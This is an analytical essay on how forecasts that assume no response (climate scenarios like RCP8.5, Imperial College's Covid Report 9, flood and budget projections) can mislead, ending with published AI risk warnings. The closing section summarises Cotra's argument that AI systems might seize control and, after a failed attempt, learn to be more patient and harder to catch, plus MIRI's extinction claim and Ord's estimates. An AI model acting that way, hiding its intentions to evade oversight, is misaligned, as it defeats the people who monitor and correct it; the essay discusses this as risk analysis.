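A forecast that leaves out the response in effect puts its chance at 0%, an estimate that is no easier to check than any other. In the example, each 10 percentage points in the chance of a response changes the overall risk by 3.5 points. If the true chance is 50%, the risk is 22.5%. A forecaster who guesses 30% or 70% will be wrong by 7 points, while one who treats the no-action figure of 40% as a forecast will be wrong by 17.5. A guess does worse than leaving the response out only if it is more than double the true chance. This can happen when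 a response is unlikely. If the true chance is 10%, a guess of 50% is wrong by 14 points and the no-action figure by only 3.5. If the forecaster publishes the guess separately, readers can correct it.

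## Why a no-action baseline can inflate apparent danger

A no-action figure can make a danger look larger than it is, but only if several things are true at once. The argument has four premises:

1. The figure leaves out some response to the danger.
2. People are likely to respond in that way.
3. Their response would reduce the harm.
4. The audience takes the figure as a forecast.

The first three premises show only that the no-action figure is higher than a forecast would be, and its author may have said so on the first page. The figure misleads people once they forget that it assumes nobody acts.

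If people are as likely to respond to a false alarm as to a real danger, a no-action figure overstates the overall risk by the chance of a response times the amount the response would reduce the risk. The figure is therefore nearly right when a response is unlikely or would achieve little. If people respond mostly to real dangers, it overstates the risk by more, as in the invented case where the no-action risk was 40% but the overall risk was 8.5%.

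### Whether people respond, and whether it helps

Readers can usually check a figure's omissions easily if its author lists the assumptions. Figures often omit less than critics suppose. For example, the projection of €239 billion a year in European flood damage still assumes that crews repair the dykes until 2100.

People tend to act quickly when a danger threatens them personally and soon. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used mobile phone data to compare visits to American businesses in neighbouring places with different Covid rules. Visits fell by about 60%, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. Governments respond less reliably when the costs come now and the benefits decades later, which is one reason their combined climate action could stall for five years despite constant warnings.

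A response can also come too late to achieve much. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe seven emissions scenarios that climate modellers will use for the next IPCC assessment. In the High scenario, the world does very little about climate change all century. In High-to-Low, emissions follow roughly the same path until about 2050, then governments cut them to net zero by 2100, perhaps because they have seen the damage. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, estimates that the world warms by 2100 by 3.3°C under High, 2.8°C under High-to-Low and 1.8°C under Low, in which governments start cutting emissions quickly now. So a forecaster who was certain that governments would respond, but only after 2050, should lower the High estimate by just 0.5°C.

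And some responses do harm, as bank runs and the federal debt show. Leaving those out makes the danger look smaller.

### Do audiences drop the condition?

There is little direct experimental evidence on this, and the nearest studies test something slightly different. A direct test would give one group of readers a no-action figure with its condition attached, give another group the same figure labelled as a forecast, and ask both what they expect to happen.

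McMahon, Stauffacher and Knutti (2015), in *The unseen uncertainties in climate change*, interviewed 43 people about a well-known IPCC graph of future warming. Each coloured line shows the warming projected for one path of emissions, and the shading around it shows how far climate models disagree about that warming. Three of the 43 were climate scientists. None of the other 40, who included members of parliament and people with doctorates in physics and mathematics, could clearly tell uncertainty about emissions apart from disagreement between models. Many thought each line was a different climate model.

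Someone who thinks the top line comes from a pessimistic model misses that it depends on what people do about emissions. Many interviewees also picked the lowest line as the best outcome for society. That line showed what would happen if greenhouse gas concentrations had stayed at their 2000 level, which was an idealised assumption and not an available choice.

But these readers mostly concluded that climate science was very uncertain, and did not take the top line as a forecast. People who think the science is that uncertain may discount a danger instead of exaggerating it. The study also tested only one graph, a rather confusing one, in interviews with no comparison group. McMahon and colleagues call for controlled experiments with different versions of the graph.

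People who keep the condition in mind can still make a related error. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) found that people tend to overestimate the chance of a particular outcome given some condition, and that prompting them to consider other outcomes does little to correct this. A reader could therefore understand that a figure assumes no response and still overestimate the danger under that assumption.

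People who use projections in their work may interpret them better. In *Visual preferences for communicating modelling*, a 2025 study of officials who had used Covid models, policymakers stressed that a model's graph was "a simulation, not what will definitely happen". But some of the staff who explained the models to them said they tried to draw attention away from the height of the peak.

There is also plenty of evidence from outside the laboratory, though it can't show how common the mistake is. Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, writes in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that consultants and banks have used climate projections "as if they were real predictions", and that people planning for climate change have often assumed that one scenario was the most likely outcome. These are professionals with time to read the documentation, so a fair number of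 newspaper readers probably make the same mistake.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Climate models take a lot of computing power to run, so modellers share a small set of standard scenarios. In 2011 energy researchers published four, each named after the extra heating it reaches by 2100, in watts per square metre. In the highest, RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple over the century and coal use grows about fivefold. It was also the only one of the four with no climate policy.

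Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, reports that the developers of RCP8.5 chose a scenario with higher emissions than about 90% of the no-policy scenarios then available. They never presented it as a likely outcome. But Keywan Riahi and colleagues described it in one paper as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning that it was at the high end of the business-as-usual range. Other researchers dropped "high-emission" and called it "business as usual", and Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

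Hundreds of papers called RCP8.5 business as usual, partly because scientists who wanted to compare a world with climate policy to one without it had few alternatives. Of the four scenarios available, only RCP8.5 had no climate policy. The team that planned the scenarios had warned against using it as the no-policy reference for the other three, because the four also differed in their assumptions about society and technology.

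In 2017 a very similar scenario, SSP5-8.5, replaced RCP8.5. In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that emissions this high "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent trends in emissions. At least the first two came about partly because people responded to the danger. The new set of scenarios has no counterpart to RCP8.5.

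#### How much of the exaggeration came from "no policy"?

RCP8.5 is only partly an example of a no-action baseline inflating a danger, because the missing policies account for less than half of the gap between it and the new Medium scenario, which keeps the policies of 2025 in place. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, compared RCP8.5 with both that scenario and the whole range of published no-policy scenarios.

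| Starting point | Warming by 2100 | Apparent progress to 2.8°C under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | About 4.5°C | 1.7°C |
| Average no-policy scenario | About 3.5°C | 0.7°C |

Someone who took RCP8.5 as a forecast would have overestimated warming under current policies by about 1.7°C. About 0.7°C of that error comes from leaving out recent climate policies and cheaper technology, and the other 1°C comes from choosing a scenario near the top of the no-policy range, well above the average. A reader who started from RCP8.5 and carefully adjusted for a likely response would therefore still have had an estimate that was far too high.

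The 0.7°C is a rough estimate, because nobody can observe a world without climate policy and the average of the scenarios that researchers happened to publish is not a forecast of one. That average is close to estimates made before the Paris Agreement of 2015, when the International Energy Agency expected 3.5°C and Climate Action Tracker 3.6°C. The final version of the Medium scenario, published in September 2026, gives 2.9°C instead of 2.8°C, but Hausfather still attributes about 0.7°C of the gap to real progress.

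The 0.7°C also doesn't measure the effect of policy alone. Solar panels might have become cheaper anyway, but German and Japanese subsidies and Chinese investment helped lower their price, so there's no clean way to separate the effect of policy from other causes.

#### Was RCP8.5 ever plausible?

The political scientist Roger Pielke argues in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* that even this account gives climate policy too much credit. He compares it to a father whose son grows a foot in four years. The father calculates that the boy will be nine feet tall at 28, feeds him well, and takes credit when he stops at six foot two. RCP8.5 required about five times the world's proven coal reserves. It also assumed that solar power would stop getting cheaper after decades of falling costs. Pielke thinks these assumptions contradicted the evidence available in 2011,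 so the scenario was wrong from the start and no response was needed to avert it.

Pielke is probably right about the coal. Hausfather and colleagues concede that a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible, although they think a doubling was quite possible. But experts at the time were less sure than Pielke suggests. Emissions had just risen by 30% in a decade. Skeptical Science's *Moving away from high-end emissions scenarios* also points out that a 2008 paper by Pielke and others criticised no-policy scenarios for assuming too much automatic progress towards clean energy. Estimates still differed widely in 2019. Energy experts in one survey gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among no-policy outcomes, while a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus estimated a 35% chance that emissions would exceed it.

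The two explanations call for different corrections. If people averted RCP8.5, its readers were wrong to ignore the response. But if the scenario was never possible, they misjudged the hazard, and adding a response to the projection would not have fixed that. The figures from Hausfather and colleagues suggest that readers made both mistakes and that the one about the hazard was somewhat larger.

Hausfather and Peters warned in 2020, in a passage quoted on RealClimate (2020), that treating the scenario as a forecast could make people think the problem was out of control and lead to poor planning. It also gave opponents of climate policy an easy target. In May 2026 President Trump announced that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". As McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) explain in *Factcheck*, the IPCC had neither developed the scenario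 nor made any such admission, and a scenario can't fail as a prediction if nobody offered it as one. Trump had treated the scenario as a forecast, as had the researchers who called RCP8.5 business as usual, and used that mistake to dismiss the danger.

A lower emissions path doesn't rule out high warming, because the climate may be more sensitive than scientists expect. Hausfather gives a central estimate of 2.9°C for current policies, with a range of 2.2°C to 3.9°C. The top of that range is above the 3.5°C central estimate for the average no-policy scenario.

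### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, better known as Report 9. They simulated, person by person, the spread of Covid through the populations of Great Britain and the United States. The simulated people lived in households, went to school or work, and met others in the community. In the main case, each infected person passed the virus to an average of 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic.

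Ferguson's team first ran the model with no response, and about 81% of people in both countries caught the virus in that simulation. They then tested a set of measures intended to slow the epidemic without stopping it: people with symptoms isolated at home, the rest of their household went into quarantine, and people over 70 reduced their contacts.

| | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the United States |
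|---|---|---|
| No response | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Best mitigation measures | About 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |

Both rows leave out deaths caused by hospitals running out of room. In the model, demand for intensive care under mitigation would have been several times even the expanded capacity, so the second row was optimistic. The team concluded that governments should instead try to suppress the epidemic with much stricter measures, which it thought might have to continue on and off until a vaccine arrived.

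The report said the unmitigated epidemic would occur in "the (unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". This is the most extreme of the usual meanings of "no action" because it excludes ordinary people's caution as well as government measures. By calling this absence "unlikely", the report acknowledged that some response was probable. As a forecast, 510,000 deaths would therefore have been too high even if the British government had done nothing, unless the collapse of hospitals had added as many deaths as ordinary caution prevented.

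Early coverage often included the no-action condition. The New York Times, in *White House Takes New Line After Dire Report on Death Toll* (2020), reported that 2.2 million Americans could die without action by the government and individuals. Some coverage began to omit the condition about ten days later. Ferguson told a parliamentary committee on 25 March that, with a lockdown now in place, British deaths would probably stay below 20,000. Some commentators reported that he had drastically cut his forecast from 510,000. He had to explain publicly that his assessment of the virus had not changed, and that the two numbers were based on different assumed responses. Report 9 had already included far lower tolls under suppression.

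President Trump instead used the same figure as a benchmark for the country's response. At a briefing on 29 March 2020, he said that if the country could hold deaths to between 100,000 and 200,000, when it might have had 2.2 million, it would have done a very good job. He acknowledged that the higher figure assumed no action, but he was still comparing the result with a world in which nobody changed their behaviour. Goolsbee and Syverson's figures on business visits suggest that part of the difference would have come about without government action. Measuring climate progress from RCP8.5 similarly makes almost any outcome look like a success, because the baseline is so bad.

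### Coastal flooding without adaptation

The gap between no action and a likely response is probably widest for coastal floods. *Coastal flood damage and adaptation costs under 21st century sea-level rise* (Hinkel, Lincke and colleagues, 2014), one of the first global estimates, assumes that the sea rises by 25 to 123 cm by 2100. If coastal countries do not adapt, floods would then cost 0.3% to 9.3% of world GDP every year and affect up to 4.6% of the world's population.

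Hinkel and colleagues wrote that damage on such a scale is "very unlikely to be tolerated by society" and that adaptation will be widespread. Protecting the coast with dykes would cost between $12 billion and $71 billion a year in 2100. Even 0.3% of today's world economy is more than $300 billion, so the dykes look well worth their cost in most of the cases they studied. They also found that damage at the end of the century depends much more on how well countries protect their coasts than on the climate or economic scenario.

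In the newer European estimates by Vousdoukas and colleagues, assuming high emissions and no adaptation gives a figure twenty times higher than assuming moderate emissions and higher dykes. Neither pessimistic assumption looks outrageous by itself, but their effects multiply.

*Projections of global-scale extreme sea levels and resulting episodic coastal flooding over the 21st century* (Kirezci, Young and colleagues, 2020) goes further by assuming no coastal defences at all, not even the dykes the Netherlands has now. Under RCP8.5, it found that floods would threaten assets worth up to 20% of world GDP by 2100. This figure measures exposure, not yearly losses, and helps identify which places depend on defences. Treating it as a forecast would mean assuming both an emissions path that was never likely and the loss of all existing coastal defences.

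However, governments may not build dykes everywhere. Dykes repay their cost mostly in cities with a lot of property to protect, and a poor country may be unable to borrow the money even when the investment is sound. Dykes also reduce average damage but may leave a small chance of a much larger disaster. Hinkel and colleagues warned that protecting long stretches of developed coast makes the consequences worse if a defence fails.

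### When current measures may not last

So far the likely response has made the danger smaller. But governments can also weaken the measures they already have, and then a baseline that leaves out new decisions can be too low. In this invented example, a country has some protection against a catastrophe, and a forecaster considers what might happen to it:

| What happens to current measures | Chance | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to overall risk |
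|---|---|---|---|
| They hold | 40% | 20% | 8 points |
| The government rolls them back | 50% | 50% | 25 points |
| The government strengthens them | 10% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| Overall | 100% | | 33.5% |

A current-policy projection would put the risk at 20%, which is 13.5 points below the forecast. This is also a no-action baseline in one common sense, because the government neither adds nor removes measures. A reader who had learned that no-action figures exaggerate risk would lower the 20% when they should raise it. If "no action" instead means that the existing measures disappear, the figure is 50%, which is 16.5 points too high.

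A forecaster can get this result without being very pessimistic about politics. A rollback adds 30 points to the risk, while strengthening the measures removes only 15, so the overall risk exceeds 20% whenever a rollback is more than half as likely as strengthening. With a 10% chance of strengthening, a 6% chance of rollback would be enough. Where measures already prevent most of the harm, a rollback can probably often add much more risk than strengthening can remove.

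The new climate scenarios allow for the possibility. High assumes that governments weaken or abandon their climate policies, and Hausfather and colleagues describe it as a more "Trumpian" future. It leads to 3.3°C, compared with 2.9°C for Medium and 2.3°C for a scenario called Medium-to-Low, in which governments strengthen their policies after a delay. With the same invented weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, expected warming would be about 3.0°C, only slightly above the current-policy figure. (Van Vuuren and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, because researchers do not agree on the judgements this would require.)

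Rollback makes less difference here than in the invented example, partly because some effects of climate policy would outlast the policies. Hausfather argues that repealing them now would not bring back the coal use of RCP8.5, because solar power, wind and batteries have become cheap. A dyke, by contrast, protects the town only as long as somebody pays for repairs. A forecaster who expects a rollback therefore has to estimate how much of the protection would remain.

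### The case for publishing no-action figures

Estimating how much a response helps requires estimating what would happen without it. Chris Smith, a climate scientist who worked on the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that researchers use no-policy scenarios "to benchmark the actions of climate policy". Report 9's no-action estimate was useful for the same reason. A minister who saw only the 250,000 British deaths projected under mitigation would have known that the outlook was terrible, but not that the measures would prevent about the same number of deaths. With both numbers, she could see that mitigation was well worth doing but not nearly enough.

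The benchmark still has to be reasonable. Progress on climate change looks nearly two and a half times as large when measured from RCP8.5 as when measured from the average no-policy scenario. People who take an inflated no-action figure as a forecast will overestimate the danger, and even those who read it correctly will overestimate what governments have achieved.

No-action figures also show the risk of dropping measures that work. When a response succeeds, the projected danger falls, which can make the response look unnecessary. Hausfather and colleagues find it ironic that President Trump mocked the old high-emissions scenario while his administration was rolling back climate policy and ordering coal plants to stay open. The lower projections depend partly on the kind of measures he was removing. They also note that the High scenario, which includes a policy rollback, now leads to roughly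 the same warming as the middle of the old no-policy range. If governments abandoned their policies, they could lose much of the progress made since the 2010s.

Climate researchers have nevertheless left a no-policy baseline out of the new set of scenarios. Schmidt defends the change, arguing that governments have already acted, so "business" is no longer "usual" and it is more useful to ask what happens if they continue, do more or backslide. That is sensible for describing the outlook, but it leaves no baseline for measuring what all existing climate policy has achieved, and people may be tempted to use High as one. Van Vuuren and colleagues say explicitly that High is neither business as usual nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, agrees but is sure that some people will ignore this.

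Treating the 0.4°C gap between High and Medium as the effect of policy alone would be misleading, because the two scenarios come from different computer models and assume different populations, economies and degrees of international cooperation. The gap between the energy agency's two main scenarios does not measure policy alone either.

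## Testing a conditional forecast after people have responded

A warning of what will happen if nobody acts is hard to disprove once somebody has acted. If the catastrophe doesn't come, the author can say that the response prevented it, and if it does, that the response was too weak and doing nothing would have been worse. Critics are just as hard to refute, since they can always say that the danger was never real and the response was a waste. For example, Britain's Covid deaths in 2020 could not show whether Report 9 was right about an epidemic in which nobody changed their behaviour, because no such epidemic took place.

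However, a conditional forecast usually rests on a chain of smaller claims, and at least some of them typically remain testable after people respond. Suppose an analyst warns in 2026 that a town will suffer €100 million of flood damage by 2050 if it leaves its dyke at 4 metres. The analyst writes down the steps: a storm will push the water to 4.3 metres, the flood will reach 2,000 houses, and each will need €50,000 of repairs. The town then raises the dyke to 5 metres and stays dry.

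In 2050 anyone can look up the highest water level. If it was 4.3 metres, the water would have overflowed the old dyke, and the analyst was right about that step. If it never passed 3.5 metres, the forecast of the water level was wrong, whatever the town did to its dyke. A surveyor can count the houses on the low ground. Only the repair bill has to be estimated from other evidence, such as floods in similar towns.

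This works because the analyst wrote the steps down beforehand. An author who had said only that the town would flood could wait until 2050 and then choose a water level that fitted the records.

### Removing the effect of later decisions

The Congressional Budget Office tests its baseline every year, even though Congress always passes laws the baseline didn't include. The office takes its old projection, adds its own estimates of what the later laws would cost, and compares the total with the actual budget. The difference is its error in forecasting things like incomes, interest rates and the number of people who claim benefits.

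In its latest evaluation, *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025*, CBO (2026) checked its June 2024 projection. After adjusting for new laws, CBO found that it had overestimated the 2025 deficit by $214 billion, or 0.7% of GDP. Its average error over the previous 40 years was 1.1%.

More than half of the $214 billion came from tariffs. The office had projected $76 billion in customs duties, but the government collected $195 billion, almost entirely because President Trump raised tariffs from February 2025. The office does not try to predict such decisions, but it counts their effects as errors because they can be difficult to separate from other effects. The test already removes the effects of decisions by Congress. Leaving out customs duties as well, to exclude the president's tariff decisions, cuts the error by more than half, to 0.3% of GDP.

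A projection can also fail this test badly. CBO found that its May 2022 projection had underestimated the 2023 deficit by 3.9% of GDP, even after removing the effect of later laws.

The test's weak point is the estimate of what those laws did. The 2025 tax act changed the student loan system, and the administration recorded savings $23 billion smaller than the office had expected from the act. The test counts that error as the baseline's, although the baseline never included the act. An error in the other direction could have hidden a real error in the baseline. Nobody can observe the 2025 budget without the act, so the test cannot fully separate errors in the baseline from errors in the estimates of later laws.

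Accuracy one year ahead is also weak evidence of accuracy in the distant years that debt warnings usually concern. In an older study that also set aside the effects of new laws, *An Evaluation of CBO's Past Deficit and Debt Projections*, CBO found an average error in projected debt of 1.7% of GDP for the first full year and 7.1% five years ahead. CBO (2024) later found that its longer-term debt projections had tended to be too high.

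### Correcting what went into the model

Climate projections depend on emissions, which people can change. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) tested 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared the projected warming with observations ending no later than 2017. Then they allowed for errors in forcing, the extra heating caused by greenhouse gases and other influences.

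They did not rerun the old models. Instead, they calculated how much warming each model produced for a given increase in forcing, and did the same for the real world:

Warming per doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. Suppose a model projected 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 watts of extra forcing, but forcing rose by only 0.8 watts and the world warmed by 0.4°C. The model projected 50% more warming than occurred, but it was right about how the climate responds to forcing, because the projected and observed ratios of warming to forcing are both 0.5°C per watt, or 1.85°C per doubling.

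Ten of the 17 projections matched the observed warming directly, and 14 matched after the adjustment. The best-known is a 1988 projection by the NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues. Their Scenario B, which they thought perhaps the most plausible of three, overestimated later warming by about 54%. It matched the observations once Hausfather and colleagues adjusted for its forcing, which rose 27% faster than actual forcing.

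Governments prevented much of that excess forcing by limiting CFCs, which warm the planet, to protect the ozone layer. Hansen's team designed its scenarios in 1983, before the Montreal Protocol set those limits. In *30 years after Hansen's testimony*, Gavin Schmidt (2018) finds that Scenario B's overestimate of CFCs is almost as large as its whole overestimate of forcing. He calculates that with the right forcing, the scenario would have shown 0.20–0.22°C of warming per decade from 1984 instead of 0.28°C. Observed warming was 0.19–0.21°C per decade.

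A projection can also pass with a larger error than that. If projected warming was 54% too high and projected forcing 27% too high, simple division gives about a fifth too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the test's margin of uncertainty. Schmidt also helped write the 2020 study and directs the institute that produced Hansen's model, so it helps that the team published its data and code.

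The adjustment can also count against a projection. One from 1970 got the temperature about right but failed the adjusted comparison. Schmidt (2019) explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* that two errors had cancelled out. The model was too sensitive to forcing, and its author had assumed too little forcing.

The hardest judgement is which errors to excuse. Zaragoza Comendador (2020), in a guest post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, accepts that modellers could not have foreseen the Montreal Protocol. But he argues that the IPCC's 1990 report overestimated carbon dioxide in the air because its main scenario had over 60% of emissions staying there. That share depends on how much carbon the oceans and forests absorb, which is a scientific question rather than a human decision. Hausfather and colleagues adjust for forcing and not for emissions,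 so they excuse this kind of error along with the effects of policy. The 1990 projection passes their test although its forcing rose 55% faster than in reality. The test is fair to the part of the model that turns forcing into warming, but someone who used the whole projection to see how much warming a given path of emissions would cause would still have been misled.

The method also works less well as the assumed path moves away from the real one. In Hansen's Scenario C, forcing barely changed after 2000, and the model that passed under Scenarios A and B failed. This is probably because the simple ratio becomes unreliable when forcing stops rising but the oceans are still warming in response to earlier increases. A no-action warning is similarly hard to test after a strong response, because the world it described is then very different from the one researchers can measure.

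### Comparing places that responded differently

If one place acts and another doesn't, the second may show what inaction leads to. Goolsbee and Syverson compared American businesses under different Covid rules in this way and found that the rules explained only a small part of the fall in visits. A forecast that assumed customers would carry on as normal unless the government stopped them would have failed this test.

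Customers stayed at home even in places without restrictions. Data from those places could therefore show what happened without a particular law, but not what would have happened if nobody had been careful, which was the assumption behind the largest figure in Report 9.

Places also choose their responses for reasons, and those reasons can affect the outcome. In this invented example, 200 towns decide whether to raise their dykes, and researchers count how many flood in the next ten years:

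| | Higher dykes | Old dykes |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed towns | 16 of 80 flood (20%) | 12 of 20 flood (60%) |
| Sheltered towns | 0 of 10 flood (0%) | 9 of 90 flood (10%) |
| All towns | 16 of 90 flood (18%) | 21 of 110 flood (19%) |

Among the exposed towns, higher dykes cut flooding by two thirds. The totals in the bottom row show almost no benefit because most of the towns that raised their dykes were the ones in most danger. Someone who read only that row would wrongly conclude that a warning about old dykes was a false alarm. Researchers can correct for exposure if somebody recorded it, but towns may also differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as how well they maintain their pumps.

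One place's response can also change what happens in another. A dyke upstream may send more water to the next town, and a lockdown in one city may keep infected travellers out of its neighbour. A neighbour that did not lock down may then have fewer infections than it would have had if no city had locked down. When a danger affects the whole world at once, researchers cannot compare the outcome with that of a world that did not respond. They can at most make local comparisons, for example to estimate how much one country's carbon tax reduced its emissions.

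### Scoring only the scenarios that came close

A forecaster who publishes several scenarios can wait to see which one comes closest to events and judge the model on that one. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of combined projections from several research teams between February 2021 and November 2022. Every round had four scenarios, usually made by combining two assumptions about one uncertainty, such as high or low vaccination, with two about another, such as whether a new variant would spread more or less easily.

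Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, first removed the 79 of 400 projected weeks that came after an unexpected variant had become dominant. Scenarios had stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before such a variant arrived. The researchers then kept the scenarios whose assumptions about vaccination and variants were closest to the data, sometimes two for the same week. This left only 31% of scenario-weeks (single weeks of single scenarios) to score.

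In those weeks, about 79% of outcomes fell inside ranges that should have contained 95%. The combined projections' ranges were therefore too narrow, though much less so than those of the typical individual model, which contained only about 40% of outcomes. The combined projections were also clearly better than assuming that cases, hospital admissions and deaths would stay at their current level.

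Two rounds of projections in 2021 missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, even though they had assumed about the right range for how easily the variant would spread. Howerton and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and that people changed their behaviour when cases were low in early summer.

The researchers could not check the early rounds' assumptions about distancing and similar measures, because no data were detailed enough to show which assumption had been closer. When nothing else separated two scenarios, they counted both as realistic. They then tested their choices by checking whether the selected scenarios had produced the best projections. This was true in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, the models were more accurate under assumptions the researchers had judged less realistic.

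Anyone using this method also has to select scenarios by their assumptions, not their results, preferably under a rule fixed in advance. Otherwise a forecaster with enough scenarios can always point to one that was right.

The larger difficulty for a no-action warning is that the unscored 69% includes the scenarios furthest from what happened. If everyone responds, the no-action scenario will be among them. A good score for a similar scenario is some evidence that the model was sound, but the model may still have been wrong about the more extreme one. Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the old models with corrected assumptions, which would make use of the discarded scenarios but would still test the models only on the events that took place.

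### When the condition fails

A prediction that a town will flood if it leaves its dyke alone is void if the town raises the dyke, just as a bet is refunded if the horse doesn't run. Formal logic usually treats an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false, but scoring predictions this way would give a perfect record to anyone who only made predictions whose conditions were never met.

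The Covid modelling hub cancelled the release of its tenth round of projections because the emergence of the Omicron variant had invalidated the round's assumptions. The projections might have been right for a world without Omicron, but nobody could test them.

Forecasters should therefore also give a probability for the condition itself, because people can score that forecast whatever happens. Suppose two forecasters both give a 40% chance of catastrophe if governments do nothing, but one gives a 90% chance that governments will do nothing and the other gives 20%. If governments then act, neither 40% forecast can be scored, but the forecasts of whether governments would do nothing can. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which here counts as 0 because governments acted. The first forecaster gets 0.81 and the second gets 0.04, and lower is better. One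 score is weak evidence, but a habit of underestimating how readily people respond would show up in scores over many warnings.

Readers can also infer from the second forecaster's 20% that the warning will probably never be tested directly. An author who gives such a figure cannot treat a remote possibility as the main outlook without saying so.

The condition also needs a precise definition and a date. If governments do half of what the forecaster had in mind, or do it three years late, both sides will argue about whether those governments "did nothing". Even when the condition holds, the outcome can be misleading, since people may have done nothing because the danger looked small.

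### Two warnings about a wheat disease

Suppose a new fungus is attacking a country's wheat, and two scientists publish warnings in 2027. The first writes, "Unless we act now, this disease will devastate our harvests."

The second writes, "If farmers spray less than 10% of the wheat area each year, there is a 30% chance that the 2030 harvest will be at least a quarter below today's. We think there is a 20% chance that they will spray so little. Where nobody sprays, we expect the fungus to advance about 50 km a year and infected fields to lose 40% of their crop. If farmers spray more, the 30% forecast no longer applies, and we will rerun our published model with the area they actually sprayed."

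Farmers spray half of the wheat area, and the 2030 harvest is 3% below today's. The first scientist can say that spraying saved the harvest, but could also have explained a 30% fall. The second scientist's forecast of a 30% fall no longer applies because farmers sprayed, but inspectors can still visit the districts where nobody did. If the fungus advanced only 10 km a year there and infected fields lost 5% of their crop, comparing those results with the second scientist's published figures would show that the forecast overestimated the disease.

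## What published AI risk warnings assume about the response

AI risk warnings differ in which responses they leave out, and people often repeat the figures without saying which. Eight well-known warnings published since 2019 include no-action baselines, expected-response baselines, a target-driven scenario and a survey that left each respondent to choose a baseline. Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe allows for the efforts that people will probably make. Ajeya Cotra's argument that AI would probably take over assumes that companies make very little effort specifically to prevent a takeover.

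### Warnings that leave out a response

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that AI systems would more likely than not take control from humanity if three assumptions held. The first is that companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat everyone. The second is that one training method, in which people rate a model's work on many kinds of task, keeps working until models can do scientific research by themselves. The third is that companies make a "naive safety effort", working hard on everyday safety but taking only the most obvious steps against a takeover.

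Cotra adopted the assumptions about racing and safety effort as a starting point for discussion, not because she believed them. Her argument is therefore a no-action baseline, and it is unusually clear because she specifies which response is missing. Companies in her scenario still stop their models from producing prejudiced speech or deleting a customer's code. If a model tried to seize control and failed, they would penalise it, though she thinks this would probably teach the model to be more patient and harder to catch.

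Cotra's own forecast of a takeover may not have been much lower than "more likely than not". Many safety researchers hoped that companies would slow down once their models became dangerous, but she was substantially less optimistic because she expected somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race ahead and put pressure on everyone else. However, she gave no probability for her assumptions and no date for the takeover, so readers can't work out how much lower her forecast should be.

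Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) leave out a different response, a decision not to build superintelligence. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone, but leaves open whether anybody will build it. Yudkowsky, Soares and colleagues make much the same argument in a separate essay, *The Problem* (2025), and say that governments could still avert the outcome. A reader could accept a 95% chance of extinction if somebody builds superintelligence, give a 10% chance that somebody does, and so put the overall risk at 9.5%.

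The condition "present techniques" is also indefinite. In the discussion under *The Problem*, one commenter argued that takeover looks about three times less likely if people can work with nearly human-level AI for three years before superintelligence arrives. Another replied that nobody can model that period with much confidence, and compared this to MIRI's reason for talking about "default outcomes". They disagree partly about the response. Three years of research on nearly human-level systems might produce better techniques, in which case the condition in the book's claim would no longer hold.

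### Ord's two figures

In an interview published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives two estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. His expected-response estimate is one in six. His business-as-usual estimate, which assumes people carry on mostly ignoring the risks, is about one in three. By an existential catastrophe he means extinction or anything else that permanently destroys humanity's potential.

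Both figures cover everything from asteroids to engineered pandemics, so neither is an estimate of AI risk alone. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten, based on a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future.

Ord compares business as usual to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, a one in three risk. He thinks people will probably remove one bullet, which lowers the risk to one in six, and could remove practically both if they really tried. The fall from one in three to one in six could reflect either a 50% chance of a response that removes all the risk or the certainty of a response that removes half of it, though the second is closer to Ord's description.

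He also suggested that one in three might deserve to be the headline figure, because it is roughly how much risk people could eliminate. This is the argument for using a no-action baseline to evaluate a response. He still made one in six his main estimate because he found "business as usual" hard to define. It could mean that efforts to reduce the risks stay at their present level or that they keep growing at their present rate. The International Energy Agency found the same ambiguity in the phrase.

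Ord's estimate of total risk doubles under business as usual, but he doesn't say that the expected response reduces every risk by the same proportion. Doubling his one in ten for AI to get a business-as-usual figure of one in five would therefore be a mistake.

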